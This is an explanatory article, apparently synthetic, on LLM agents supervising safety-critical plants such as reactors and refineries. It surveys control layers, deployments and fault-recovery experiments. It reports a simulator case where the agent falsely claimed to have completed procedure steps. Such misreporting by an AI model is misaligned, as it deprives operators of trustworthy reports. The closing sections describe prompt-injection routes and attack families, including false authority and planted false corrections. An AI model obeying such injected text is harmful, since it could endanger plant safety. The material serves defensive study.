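# Language Model Agents as Supervisors of Safety-Critical Plants: Can Adversarial Pressure Degrade Their Decisions?

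## What would a language model do as the supervisor of a plant?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Connected to instruments and controls, it could take over part of the work of the people who run a power station, a refinery or an electricity grid. Researchers have begun to test this, mostly in simulators, and utilities already use language models for tasks other than control. These plants are safety-critical, meaning a wrong decision in the control room can cause a fire, an explosion or a release of toxic or radioactive material. A language model also adds a risk that older control equipment lacks, because anyone who can get text into its input may be able to influence what it does. How much damage an outsider could do that way depends first on where in the plant the model is used and what its owners let it do.

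### The layers of control

One example of a plant is a heated tank in a food or chemical works. Liquid flows in at the top, an electric heater inside the tank warms it, and it leaves through a valve at the bottom. The next stage of the process needs the liquid at 70 °C, and the liquid in the tank should stay two metres deep.

Automatic loops do the minute-by-minute work. About once a second, the level controller reads the level gauge, compares the reading with the target (the setpoint), and adjusts the outlet valve according to the difference, opening it further if the tank is too full and closing it a little if it is too empty. Most such controllers also account for how long the difference has lasted and how fast it is changing, which is why the method is called proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. A second loop controls temperature the same way by varying the power to the heater.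 Neither loop has any information about why the tank should be two metres deep.

Someone has to choose the targets of two metres and 70 degrees, and change them when a thicker liquid arrives or a pump starts to vibrate. This is supervisory control, the layer above the automatic loops, where people set targets, choose procedures and handle faults. They make these decisions minutes or hours apart, using much more than gauges, including the logbook, the manual and phone calls from the maintenance crew.

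The protection system is separate from both. On the tank it might be a second thermometer, wired to a switch that cuts the heater off at 95 °C. Engineers call such a shutdown a trip. The protection system has its own sensor and wiring, so a fault in the temperature loop cannot disable it, and it works regardless of what the operator wants. Curtiss-Wright's *Digital Control System Purdue University* describes the same division on a small research reactor, where staff watch the reactor on a set of screens and the reactor trips automatically if certain parameters exceed their limits. The computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), and official guidance now exists on using AI in OT.

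A working trip limits the harm a bad supervisor can do, but it guards only against the conditions its designers thought of. If the operator lowers the level target until the heater stands half out of the liquid, the bare metal can overheat while the thermometer, still under the surface, reads a harmless 70 °C. A low-level trip would close this gap, but others would remain. Operators can also bypass trips for maintenance, and a plant still needs supervision after it has tripped. Just after shutdown, a nuclear reactor still gives off several per cent of its full power as heat from the decay of radioactive material in the fuel, and cooling has to continue for days. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the protection system shut the reactor down within seconds and the emergency pumps started automatically. The operators then misread the state of the cooling system and throttled the pumps,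 and about half of the core melted.

### The crew and what it guards

In a US nuclear control room, reactor operators work the controls. A senior reactor operator directs them, following written procedures, and a shift manager has overall command. US regulators added a shift technical advisor after the Three Mile Island accident. The advisor does not operate equipment, but independently judges whether the plant is responding as it should. They all train on simulators. Halldale's *Nuclear Reactor Developer Commissions High-Fidelity Training Simulator* notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, requires every candidate operator and senior operator to pass written, operational and simulator-based examinations. NRC rules also allow only licensed operators and senior operators to use the controls that directly change a reactor's power.

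Almost everything the crew does follows a written procedure. Emergency procedures at many plants have two columns. The left column gives an action and the response the crew should see, and the right column gives the step to take if that response doesn't appear. An operator who receives an order repeats it back, and the supervisor confirms it before anyone touches a switch. For important steps, a colleague also checks that it is the right switch. Authority runs down a single chain, so a message from head office or a supplier only informs the person in command, and the crew doesn't act on it without that person's order. A senior operator must approve any emergency departure from the conditions of the plant's licence.

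When something goes badly wrong, the crew falls back on a short list of critical safety functions, the few conditions that must hold for the plant to be safe whatever the cause of the trouble. A widely used set of guidelines for pressurised water reactors, the commonest type, has six of them:

- the chain reaction stays shut down
- water keeps cooling the core
- there is somewhere for the heat to go
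- the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant stay intact
- the containment building stays intact
- there is enough coolant in the system

The crew checks them in that order, with a small decision tree for each, and a serious threat to one of them takes precedence over whatever procedure the crew was following. A major advantage of this scheme is that it works without a diagnosis. At Three Mile Island, more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak through a stuck-open relief valve. A crew that keeps checking whether water is cooling the core can act correctly before it knows about the valve. The functions also give a clear standard for judging a machine that does the same job. NRT-Bench, a June 2026 test in which five LLM agents run a simulated nuclear control room under attack, counts an attack as successful when the team loses one of these functions.

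### From text to valve

An LLM agent is a large language model that repeatedly reads information, decides what to do and acts through software tools. In outline, ordinary software would collect the tank's level and temperature, the alarms and the shift notes, and pass them to the model as text, along with a description of its job and a list of the commands it may use. The model would reply with one of the commands, for example a new level target of 1.5 metres. The software would carry out the command and add the result to the text, and the cycle would repeat.

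A cycle typically takes seconds, which is too slow for many automatic loops and much too slow for a trip, but fast enough for most supervisory work. Supervisory work is also where the ability to read manuals and maintenance notes is most useful. But reading text creates a problem that a PID controller, which has no input for messages, doesn't have. Orders from the owner, gauge readings and messages from strangers all reach the model as text, and its training largely determines how much weight it gives each of them.

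The consequences of a bad decision depend on how much authority the agent has. An agent may only advise. It points out that the tank is running low and suggests closing the outlet a little, and the operator decides whether to enter the command. Emerson (2026), a maker of control systems, has announced agents of this kind for power and water plants. If the start-up of a steam turbine stalls, one of them looks for the reason and sends the operator a recommended fix. Another ranks alarms by importance when hundreds arrive at once. Emerson promises that operators "always retain command".

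An agent with more authority prepares the command itself and waits for a person to approve it. The person still makes the final decision, as they do when the agent only gives advice, but they now check the agent's proposal instead of working out what to do themselves, and a single click sends the command to the plant. An agent that acts directly does not wait for approval, and people learn of its decision afterwards from the log or an alarm.

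A plant can mix these arrangements. The same agent might sort alarms on its own, need approval to change a setpoint and have no connection to the trip. The agent's influence also depends on how operators treat its suggestions, not only on its formal role. If a tired night shift accepts every suggestion from an agent that is only meant to advise, the agent is in effect running the plant.

### Error, bad data and pressure

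Some bad decisions are plain mistakes, as when the agent on the tank picks the wrong procedure or confuses centimetres with inches. Language models make such mistakes in nuclear work too. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers new era nuclear AI* reports that Atomic Canyon, a Californian company that builds search tools for nuclear plants, tried commercial models and found that they struggled with the industry's jargon every time. Such models also sometimes "hallucinate", meaning that they state false things fluently.

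Other bad decisions are reasonable responses to bad information. At Three Mile Island, a lamp on the control panel went out when the relief valve received the signal to close. The valve stayed open, but the operators took the dark lamp as evidence that it had shut. A language model that received the same indication as a line of text could easily draw the same conclusion.

Deliberate pressure differs from both because a person chooses the input for its effect. For example, an attacker posing as the maintenance department might tell the agent that the tank gauge reads half a metre low and ask it to lower the target level by half a metre before the end of the shift. The gauge is in fact correct, so if the agent complies, the heater ends up closer to the surface. The attacker could instead forge the gauge reading, in which case the agent receives deliberately bad data.

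The causes need separate treatment because they have to be measured differently. An engineer can estimate the rate of ordinary error by running the agent through a thousand typical shifts, and the rate of gauge failure from maintenance records. Neither rate is a reliable guide to what happens under attack. Suppose that one situation in a thousand leads the agent to uncover the heater. If situations arise at random, that means one accident in a thousand shifts, but an attacker who has found out which situation it is can produce it repeatedly. Similarly, a spare gauge is a good defence against chance failure but a poor one against an attacker who can falsify both gauges.

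### Where deployment stands in late 2026

US nuclear plants have adopted language models quickly, so far mainly for reading and writing. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered AI tools during the year and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the report at length. The report mainly covers two suppliers, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, and says that humans oversee both companies' language models, which "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". The models run searches that help staff file paperwork with the regulator or find out how a plant solved a problem years ago.

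Atomic Canyon began offering NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, to the whole US fleet in August 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), it consists of two assistants. One answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other finds records of similar past events and lets the user question the results. The search models were trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC material, and early users in a six-month pilot included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. The company had already installed a related product at the Diablo Canyon plant in California in November 2024. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) adds that NIVA draws on operating records and corrective procedures for equipment, and that a troubleshooting tool is in development.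 Troubleshooting affects the plant more directly than paperwork does. If a technician repairs a pump by following a procedure that the assistant found, the assistant has influenced the repair even though it isn't connected to the pump.

Licensing documents are the other main use. Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient* describes a trial by two national laboratories, Microsoft and the start-up Everstar, in which an AI tool converted a large safety document into the format for a commercial licence in one day, a job that usually takes a team of experts four to six weeks. The tool flagged some of the missing information, and a specialist then checked the result. Bill Gates, the founder of the reactor company TerraPower, told visitors to its Wyoming site in October that the company uses AI to check designs and to help with NRC permits,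 according to Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). In the same article, Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory says such tools get the work "between 70 and 90%" of the way, with the expert responsible for the result.

The line *IEEE Spectrum* draws between paperwork and operations is already a little blurred. In July Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with operator logs, procedures and condition reports (the notes in which staff record defects) so that engineers can diagnose faults and handle alarms in real time. Nuclearn, which sells the tool, says that it is live at several nuclear plants and that its users respond to alarms faster. The tool only gives advice, but that advice is about equipment that is running at the time, and some of its input is free text that many people at a plant can write. Engineers at Argonne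 National Laboratory are working on something similar for operators. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes how they combine an existing diagnostic program with generative AI to give operators the diagnosis in clear language.

Two other nuclear projects are less relevant than they sound. In one, in July 2026, researchers in Idaho remotely and automatically adjusted the power of PUR1, the research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, with no one on site moving the control rods by hand. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how they first used an ordinary digital control loop, then a reinforcement learning model, which is a program that learns by trial and error which adjustments score best. The laboratory mentions no language model. The reactor is licensed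 for only 10 kilowatts, about what an electric shower uses, and its own safety system could override the controller throughout. A controller of this type takes in and puts out numbers, so false readings could lead it to make the wrong adjustments, but nobody could persuade it with words.

The other project puts AI into training simulators. In August 2026, GSE Solutions, which builds them, agreed with Nuclearn to use AI to let instructors write scenarios in ordinary language and to summarize how trainees performed. The announcement refers only to "AI capabilities", but a language model is a fair guess here. Clarence Oxford's *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (2025) reports that Nuclearn has its own language model with 32 billion parameters, though neither company has confirmed that the simulators will use it. Nuclearn's plan to use simulator data to build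 "AI-assisted operator decision support" is more relevant to the question of LLM supervisors, since that would mean advising the people at the controls.

Outside the nuclear industry, AI has gone further into control, but often it is not a language model or its makers do not specify its type. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a refinery where FKDPP, again a reinforcement learning algorithm, controls the process directly. It kept every batch within specification and left operators free for supervisory tasks. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* reports that a Honeywell system has given operators guidance on alarms at the company's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, since January 2026. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) describes a proof of concept for "AI-powered autonomous operations" that the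 petrochemical company Borouge completed with Honeywell at its Ruwais site in the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Public accounts of these two Honeywell projects do not specify the type of model.

China Energy, a state-owned coal and power group, has the largest reported set of agents that definitely run on a language model. ECNS's *China Energy deploys 100+ AI agents across industrial chain, boosting productivity* (2026) reports more than 100 agents, including 41 in power generation, all running on the group's own model, Qingyuan. A company executive said the first deployments cut daily manual tasks by 91.8% at one large coal-fired station. The published figures do not show whether that cut came from automating reports and inspection rounds or from agents operating equipment. In South Korea, LG Electronics and the operator of the Sihwa Lake tidal power station have so far only signed a memorandum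 to explore agents that would assess risks and recommend operating strategies, according to The Korea Times' *LG Electronics brings AI and robotics to world's largest tidal power plant* (2026).

None of these companies has announced that a language model may change a setpoint on a running plant without a human in between. Researchers have tried this on a much smaller scale. In one laboratory experiment, a language model set the power of two heaters on a bench-top kit and held the target temperature about as well as a PID controller.

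## Why put a language model in the control room, and how well does it run a plant when nobody is attacking?

The case for putting a language model in a control room rests on parts of the supervisor's job such as handling faults nobody planned for, reading the paperwork and telling colleagues what is going on. Holding two heaters at a set temperature doesn't require one. Since 2024, researchers have tested parts of the supervisor's job on laboratory kits and in simulators, with nobody trying to interfere.

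### What a language model could add

Conventional automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, calls such a system an automaton. It is reliable under the conditions its designers foresaw but cannot adapt to others. On the heated tank, a rule might close the outlet valve whenever the level drops. If the level is dropping because a seam has split, closing the valve won't stop the leak, and there may be no rule for split seams. A human operator would infer the leak from a report of a wet floor and general knowledge of tanks. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about tanks and leaks, so it might be able to do the same.

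Vyas and Mercangöz (2024), in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, argue mainly that rule-based systems fail on rare events, and that ordinary machine learning does too because it has too few past examples to learn from. Human operators don't handle rare events perfectly either. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) points out that operators have little practice with rare faults and must deal with them under time pressure while alarms flood in.

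Much of what people know about a plant exists only as text. A PID controller can't use a maintenance note that a valve sticks below 20%, but a language model can. It can also answer operators' questions. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an experimental rig where an operator can ask in plain language whether it is safe to raise the power. The software adds the current readings to the question, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the answer. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Detection to Action* that engineers could cover a new fault or sensor by adding a description of it to the plant's database, where a conventional system might need a redesigned controller.

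A language model can also give reasons for its decision, which matters if a person has to approve it. An operator who reads "cut the feed because the cooling valve is not responding" can check the valve.

The last argument is about staffing. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, note that small modular reactors, which are much smaller than today's power reactors, are meant partly for remote places such as military bases, where a plant would have to run with fewer people. Ordinary factories are short of workers too, and Vyas and Mercangöz cite an industry estimate that 2.1 million US manufacturing jobs could be unfilled by 2030. This is probably the argument that will persuade owners, but a smaller staff also leaves fewer people to notice the agent's mistakes.

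### What could go wrong without an attacker

For a plant supervisor, the most dangerous hallucinations are false statements about the plant. *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025) describes an example from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). While following a written procedure in a reactor simulator, the system occasionally reported that it had checked a variable or changed a value when it had not. When the researchers explicitly told it to carry out the step again, it did. Developers could catch many such errors by adding software that compares the agent's reports with the log of commands it sent.

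Language models also vary from run to run. A model usually picks each word with some randomness from a set of probabilities, so the same alarm can lead to different commands. Developers can turn the randomness down, as Vyas and Mercangöz did, but small changes in the input can still change the answer. In one test by Vyas, Gill and colleagues, a model recovered the plant from the same weakened pump in only five of ten runs. A single passed test is therefore weak evidence that a language model will pass again, whereas a conventional controller will repeat its result under identical conditions.

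Slow decisions are another problem. In an experiment on real heaters, Vyas and Mercangöz measured an average of 34 seconds per decision and a maximum of 73. The heaters stayed on while the model produced its answer, so the answer could be based on an outdated temperature. This mismatch led the model to make more attempts, which lengthened the delay.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can inspect the model's reasoning. An engineer can trace a trip through its wiring or code and show why it will act at 95 °C. A language model's output comes from a calculation with up to billions of learned numbers. The same calculation produces the reasons the model writes down, so they may not describe how it reached the decision. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, argues that this opacity is fundamentally at odds with the safety requirements of nuclear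 energy.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) describes how researchers further trained a small Google model, Gemma-3-1b-it, on material about boiling water reactors. They compared activity inside the model before and after the training and found a small set of artificial neurons whose behaviour had changed significantly. This helps locate what the model learned, but it is far from enough to predict what the model would do in an emergency.

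For now, people mostly learn a model's tendencies by watching it. Lee, Roy and colleagues trained a model on a balanced mix of four ways of moving a reactor's control rods, and found that it moved a single bank of rods about 95% of the time. Nobody had programmed that preference, though it may be harmless or even sensible.

### Propose, check and try again

Most researchers respond to these weaknesses by putting a check between the model and the plant. The agent proposes an action, software tests it in a simulation, and a validator either accepts it or sends it back to the agent with a reason, a step called reprompting.

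Vyas, Gill and colleagues built a detailed version for a simulated chemical reactor, a stirred tank in which liquids react and give off heat. A cooling jacket around the tank removes the heat. Three PID loops control the feed, the level and the temperature, and the language model may change only their targets. The faults the researchers introduced included a cooling valve stuck nearly closed.

The steps below follow their system, with round numbers invented for illustration. In normal operation, 100 litres of feed a minute produce 50 kilowatts of heat, and the jacket removes all of it. In this example, the heat is proportional to the feed. The valve then sticks, so the jacket can remove only 30 kilowatts, and the temperature starts to climb from 80 °C towards a limit of 95 °C.

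1. A conventional program compares the readings with their normal ranges, detects the fault and identifies it.
2. Software looks up the relevant part of the plant in a database (what is connected to what, which commands exist, what the limits are) and gives it to the language model along with the fault. One agent chooses the operating state the plant should move to, and a second chooses new targets. It proposes lowering the temperature target to 75 °C.
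3. The software tries this on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant, with the valve stuck. The temperature controller calls for more coolant, the valve doesn't move, and the simulated temperature passes 95 °C.
4. The validator, which relies mainly on fixed rules, rejects the proposal. It reports that the temperature broke its limit while the cooling valve could open no further.
5. The software adds this to the prompt, and the agent proposes cutting the feed to 80 litres a minute. That still produces 40 kilowatts, 10 more than the jacket can remove. The temperature rises more slowly but still too far, so the validator rejects this too.
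6. The agent proposes 55 litres a minute, which produces 27.5 kilowatts. The simulated temperature comes back down, the validator approves, and the new target goes to the plant.

The plant now makes little more than half as much product, but it keeps running. If the agent had used up its five retries, a fixed fallback policy would have taken over. Those runs count as failures even when the plant stays safe, so the success rates measure how often the model solved the problem, a stricter standard than how often the plant stayed safe.

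A simple rule could have done the same by reducing the feed when the cooling valve can open no further and the temperature is rising. The agent's main advantage here is that nobody had to write that rule. The validation step weakens the stronger claim that a language model can handle faults nobody foresaw. As Vyas, Gill and colleagues acknowledge, the digital twin can only test an action against faults that someone has already modelled. If the fault were truly new, the agent might propose a good action, but the validator could not reliably confirm that it was good.

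### How often the loop recovers from a fault

The same researchers tested two small OpenAI models on this reactor and on a simulated set of four mixing tanks, running each fault ten times per model. The table shows how many of each ten runs succeeded.

| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks | Pump fails | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing tanks | Pump weakens | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing tanks | Blockage | 10 | 10 |
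| Mixing tanks | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing tanks | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Pump weakens | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck | 10 | 4 |

On the mixing tanks, the newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, recovered from all 50 faults and the older one from 41. (The published totals, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, appear to include ten runs without a fault.) On the reactor, the scores were 28 and 23 out of 30. Even newer models would probably do better. But if the runs are independent, 50 successes out of 50 are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. That would be far too high for a safety-critical plant, and only many more runs could rule it out.

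On the mixing tanks, the older model always switched on the pumps and valves it needed, but it also switched on extra ones. In the scenario with the weakened pump, the planning agent chose a suitable state, but the agent choosing the equipment then reconsidered the fault and turned the weak pump on as well. In that scenario, 71 of the model's 184 activations were wrong.

Retrying corrected only some mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two retries for the stuck cooling valve and always solved it. GPT-4o-mini either solved that fault on the first attempt or not at all. Vyas, Gill and colleagues conclude that feedback can correct passing errors but not a model's failure to understand where the fault is. In their tests, the monitoring software had already identified the fault for the model.

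A run took 33 seconds on average on the mixing tanks and 52 seconds on the reactor with GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers consider this acceptable for slow processes but not for those that need a response in milliseconds. They did not run a conventional fault-recovery system on the same faults, so the experiment shows that the loop can work, but not that it is better than what plants already have.

### Against conventional methods

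Simpler experiments allow a more direct comparison with older methods, which perform well. In Vyas and Mercangöz's first test, in 2024, a language model acted as a thermostat. For 40 minutes, it had to turn a small heater off above 27 °C and on again below 25 °C. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 60% of the time at the first attempt and 85% after a validator sent back its mistakes. GPT-4o reached 99.8%, while an ordinary thermostat follows this rule every time.

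Correct decisions also did not always keep the temperature in the band. It was outside the band for 1,174 of the 2,400 seconds under GPT-4o, and for 1,337 seconds under GPT-4, which was right 96% of the time but decided only about once every 19 seconds. Some of this overshoot comes from the task, since the heater switches off only after the temperature has passed 27 °C and leftover heat keeps warming the sensor. Without a real thermostat on the same kit for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the rest the model caused.

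The 2025 experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz did include a conventional controller. The task was to hold the average temperature of two heaters steady while a fan cooled one of them. On the real heaters, the average error was 1.03 degrees with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with PID control, a difference of about 35%. In a digital twin, which removed the disturbances of the room and paused while the model was working, the error was 0.62 degrees with GPT-3.5 and 0.21 with PID, or about three times as high. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the result as similar to PID control despite these gaps. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5 on the twin, with an error of 0.82 degrees, although it controlled the heaters more smoothly.

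The model made some errors in physics. It sometimes ignored heat lost to the air, or gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In one series of predictions, it had a heater warming by 3.7 degrees over 27 seconds, when the correct figure was 0.5 degrees. A simulation can catch these errors, which is a good reason to use one alongside the model.

Language models do better at planning. The same paper tested this with finite-state machines, which map the modes a plant can be in and the permitted moves between them. The heated tank's modes might be filling, heating, draining and fault. Each model had to find a permitted route from a faulty mode to normal operation on randomly generated maps with 4 to 25 modes. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time within five retries, usually at the first attempt. Llama 3.2, a much smaller open model, solved only 30% of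 the largest maps, and most of its retries repeated a route despite instructions in the prompt to avoid it.

A standard search algorithm would find the shortest route on every one of these maps in a fraction of a second. A language model is worth using only if the map is incomplete or the choice between routes depends on something written in words, and neither was true in this test.

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a harder problem: fixing faults in simulated power grids of up to 69 buses, the junctions where lines and customers connect. The grids had up to 29 violations at once, including overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits and areas cut off from supply. A planning agent could operate switches, use batteries or cut customers' demand. Other software tried the agent's plans on a copy of the network and undid any that made things worse.

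Four of the six models resolved every scenario. The two smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-nano, resolved 63% and 44%. The fastest model took under six seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues claim an advantage over traditional methods, but they compared language models only with each other and left a comparison with optimal power flow, the standard mathematical method, to future work. They also made the task easier by letting the agent place a battery at any junction it chose, which a real operator can do only if a battery is already there.

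### In a reactor simulator

The KAERI experiments are closer to the job of a control room crew. Lee, Kim and Yu connected a language model to a simulator that the International Atomic Energy Agency distributes for training, which models a small pressurised water reactor. They divided the work between a supervisor and two agents, one that reads the instruments and one that follows written procedures.

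In the first test, the language model system and a human each raised the reactor from zero to 8% power ten times. This requires withdrawing control rods and diluting the neutron-absorbing boron in the coolant without letting the power rise so fast that the reactor shuts down. The system was 7.15% faster on average and more consistent, taking about 1,500 seconds every time, while the human took roughly 1,500 to 1,700. That consistency is useful, but it may have little to do with the language model, because the supervisor can start a heat-up by calling a prewritten function. The test therefore probably compares a program with manual operation more than it compares two operators' judgement.

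In the second test, the system had to follow a procedure for lowering the power to 90% and raising it again. It asked for approval before each step, and during this test it claimed to have done things it had not.

In the third, the researchers simulated a break in a main steam line and told the system to diagnose the reactor and start cooling it down if a shutdown was likely. A separate neural network, trained on eleven known scenarios, made the diagnosis, so the language model only had to read the result and choose the response. The system started the cool-down, but the cool-down did not succeed, which the researchers attributed to the limits of the simulator.

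In later work at KAERI, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could handle an abnormal boron concentration using a prediction program and the plant's documents, and whether it could write a new procedure modelled on an existing one (*Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*). They conclude that it can carry out commands and adapt operating parameters. Another KAERI study, *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026), compared a single agent with a team of agents.

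An alternative to using a general-purpose model is to train one for the task. Lee, Roy and colleagues trained a small language model, with 360 million parameters, to write control rod movements for a requested change in power. After training on 1,000 simulated examples, the model came within 1% of the requested power in 6% of runs. After training on 100,000, it did so in 92% of runs and made no errors of more than 10%. The task was a single step under normal conditions, and the researchers describe the model as one component of a larger safety system, not yet tested with sensor faults or abnormal operation.

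### Every input was honest

In all these experiments, the agent's instructions came from the researchers, and nobody forged the plant data. The faulty sensor on the mixing tanks is only a partial exception, because the monitoring software identified the fault for the agent. Zhang and colleagues mention violations caused by cyberattacks, but those attacks damage the grid, and the agent still receives accurate data about the damaged network.

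This limits what a plant owner can conclude from the success rates. A validator that works well against honest mistakes may depend on the same data as the agent. In the stuck-valve example, suppose an attacker forges the readings so that the cooling looks normal. The monitoring program may never raise the alarm. If the agent proposes keeping the feed at 100 litres a minute, the digital twin will start its simulation from a healthy plant and find nothing wrong.

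The experiments also made little use of the free text that is supposed to justify using a language model. The agents mostly received tidy readings, plant descriptions and procedures, with no shift notes or messages from contractors. An outsider could hide instructions for the agent in such notes and messages, an attack known as prompt injection. Vyas, Gill and colleagues say an industrial version of their system would need protection against this attack, but they did not test any.

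## How can an outsider put pressure on the agents?

Suppose the agent that supervises the heated tank has three texts in its input: a standing job description from the plant's owner, a request from the shift engineer to keep the level steady, and a maintenance note from a document system that contractors can edit. The agent should obey the owner and the engineer and treat the note only as information. But if a contractor adds an instruction to lower the level to the note, the agent may obey that too.

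### Why words alone can be an attack

*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated testing of agents, writes a model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's standing instructions, u is the user's message, and d is everything the agent retrieves, including documents, tool outputs, web pages and messages from other agents. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text into d. The attack works if the model treats that text as an instruction and acts against the intent of s or u. In a direct injection, as *AgentVisor* (2026) defines it, the attacker poses as the user and writes u.

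The notation keeps the three parts separate, but the model processes them as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to rank the owner's instructions above retrieved text, but the model does not always follow that ranking. It also cannot verify who wrote a message, such as one labelled as coming from the shift manager, because it sees only the text. Software around the model can verify a digital signature before passing the message on.

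An attacker can mislead a model with a false fact, without giving it an order. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five language models turn synthetic industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and maintenance notes, into structured records. In the documents or at the end of the prompt, they planted either an order to ignore the model's instructions or a false correction to a fact. The most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet identified inconsistently in the paper, never followed the orders but used the false fact in 45% of trials. GPT-4o followed the orders in 30% of trials and used the false fact in 100%.

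When the task was to write maintenance work orders, false corrections succeeded in 97% of trials across the five models. Three of the models were small, so these rates are a poor guide to how the best current models would perform. The difference between giving an agent orders and giving it false corrections probably matters more than the exact rates. Watson and colleagues suggest that a correction looks like ordinary work, and control rooms receive genuine corrections all the time.

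### How this differs from older attacks on plants

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, had to reach the computers that controlled the machines. It also made the control room displays show normal operation. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, call this deception crucial, because such an attack works only if the operators believe they don't need to intervene.

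Other intrusions also needed a way into a plant's computers. Chatham House describes how the Slammer worm reached systems at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in 2003 through an IT consultant's infected device, apparently by accident. *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) lists two intrusions that led to data leaks, one through a USB stick at the German plant Gundremmingen in 2016 and one through phishing emails at the South Korean operator KHNP in 2014.

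Attacks on conventional AI usually also need access to data. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2024) studied a neural network that KAERI is developing to diagnose faults. An attacker would have to alter the plant data fed to the network or contaminate its training examples to cause a wrong diagnosis. The researchers were interested in the smallest alterations that would work, since large ones could make the operators suspicious.

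An attacker can send messages to the agent without breaking into the plant's computer systems if the owner has connected it to something outsiders can write to, such as a mailbox or a supplier's document feed. The message arrives through a channel that is meant to be open, and it contains no malicious code for a virus scanner to find. Phishing also uses words, but usually as a first step towards getting a password or access to a computer. If the agent can change setpoints, the attacker might only need to persuade it.

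Lee and Seong (2019) observed that nuclear security guidelines had focused on keeping records and blocking physical access, and that nobody had yet considered operators taking wrong actions because of a cyberattack. If a plant's owner let the agent read nothing from outside, an attacker would once again have to break into the network to influence it, but the agent would lose much of its usefulness.

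### Four routes into the control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes which outsiders might write to a control room and what they could do. The attacker can only send messages. It cannot write on the crew's internal message system, pose there as one of the five crew members, change the state of the plant directly or read the agents' instructions. The paper does not cover physical access, genuine operator credentials, forged instrument readings or attacks on the company that hosts the model.

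An outsider can put pressure on the agents by sending them regulatory notices, questions from the public or requests for work. The attacker needs little more than an address to write to. Real plants have offices that handle such mail, so it reaches the agent only if the owner has given the agent that job.

Another attacker poses as internal management or maintenance staff. These people have legitimate reasons to message a control room, and their genuine requests are much like the forged ones, so the agents may not be able to detect a forgery from its content alone.

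A supply-chain attacker tampers with a vendor's advisory or a draft revision of a procedure. Plants depend on vendors to report defects, and crews learn to follow procedures closely. In a well-run plant, engineers review a draft before the crew uses it. But an agent that searches the document system directly might find the draft next to the approved version and use the draft by mistake.

The last route is a compromised auxiliary agent, another AI system that the crew may consult, such as an assistant that ranks alarms or diagnoses pumps. The attacker controls what this assistant tells the crew, and the crew has reason to trust it because the owner installed it. Plants that buy assistants from several suppliers would have more of these routes to protect.

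Every message in NRT-Bench also carries a signature, and one of the optional defences checks it against a list of valid ones. The attacker doesn't know the valid signatures at the start, so it has to forge one. This is a reasonable model of a stranger, but a vendor whose systems have been hacked could send a tampered notice with a valid signature.

### The duties that attackers exploit

NRT-Bench groups its attacks into four families: false authority, false urgency, gradual escalation and attempts to extract hidden information. They are hard to defend against partly because each exploits something a good operator should do.

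In a false authority attack, the attacker poses as a manager, regulator or vendor and asks for an action that the agent should not take on that person's word. This exploits the duty to follow the chain of command. A language model may not apply the human crew's rule about such messages even when the rule is in its instructions.

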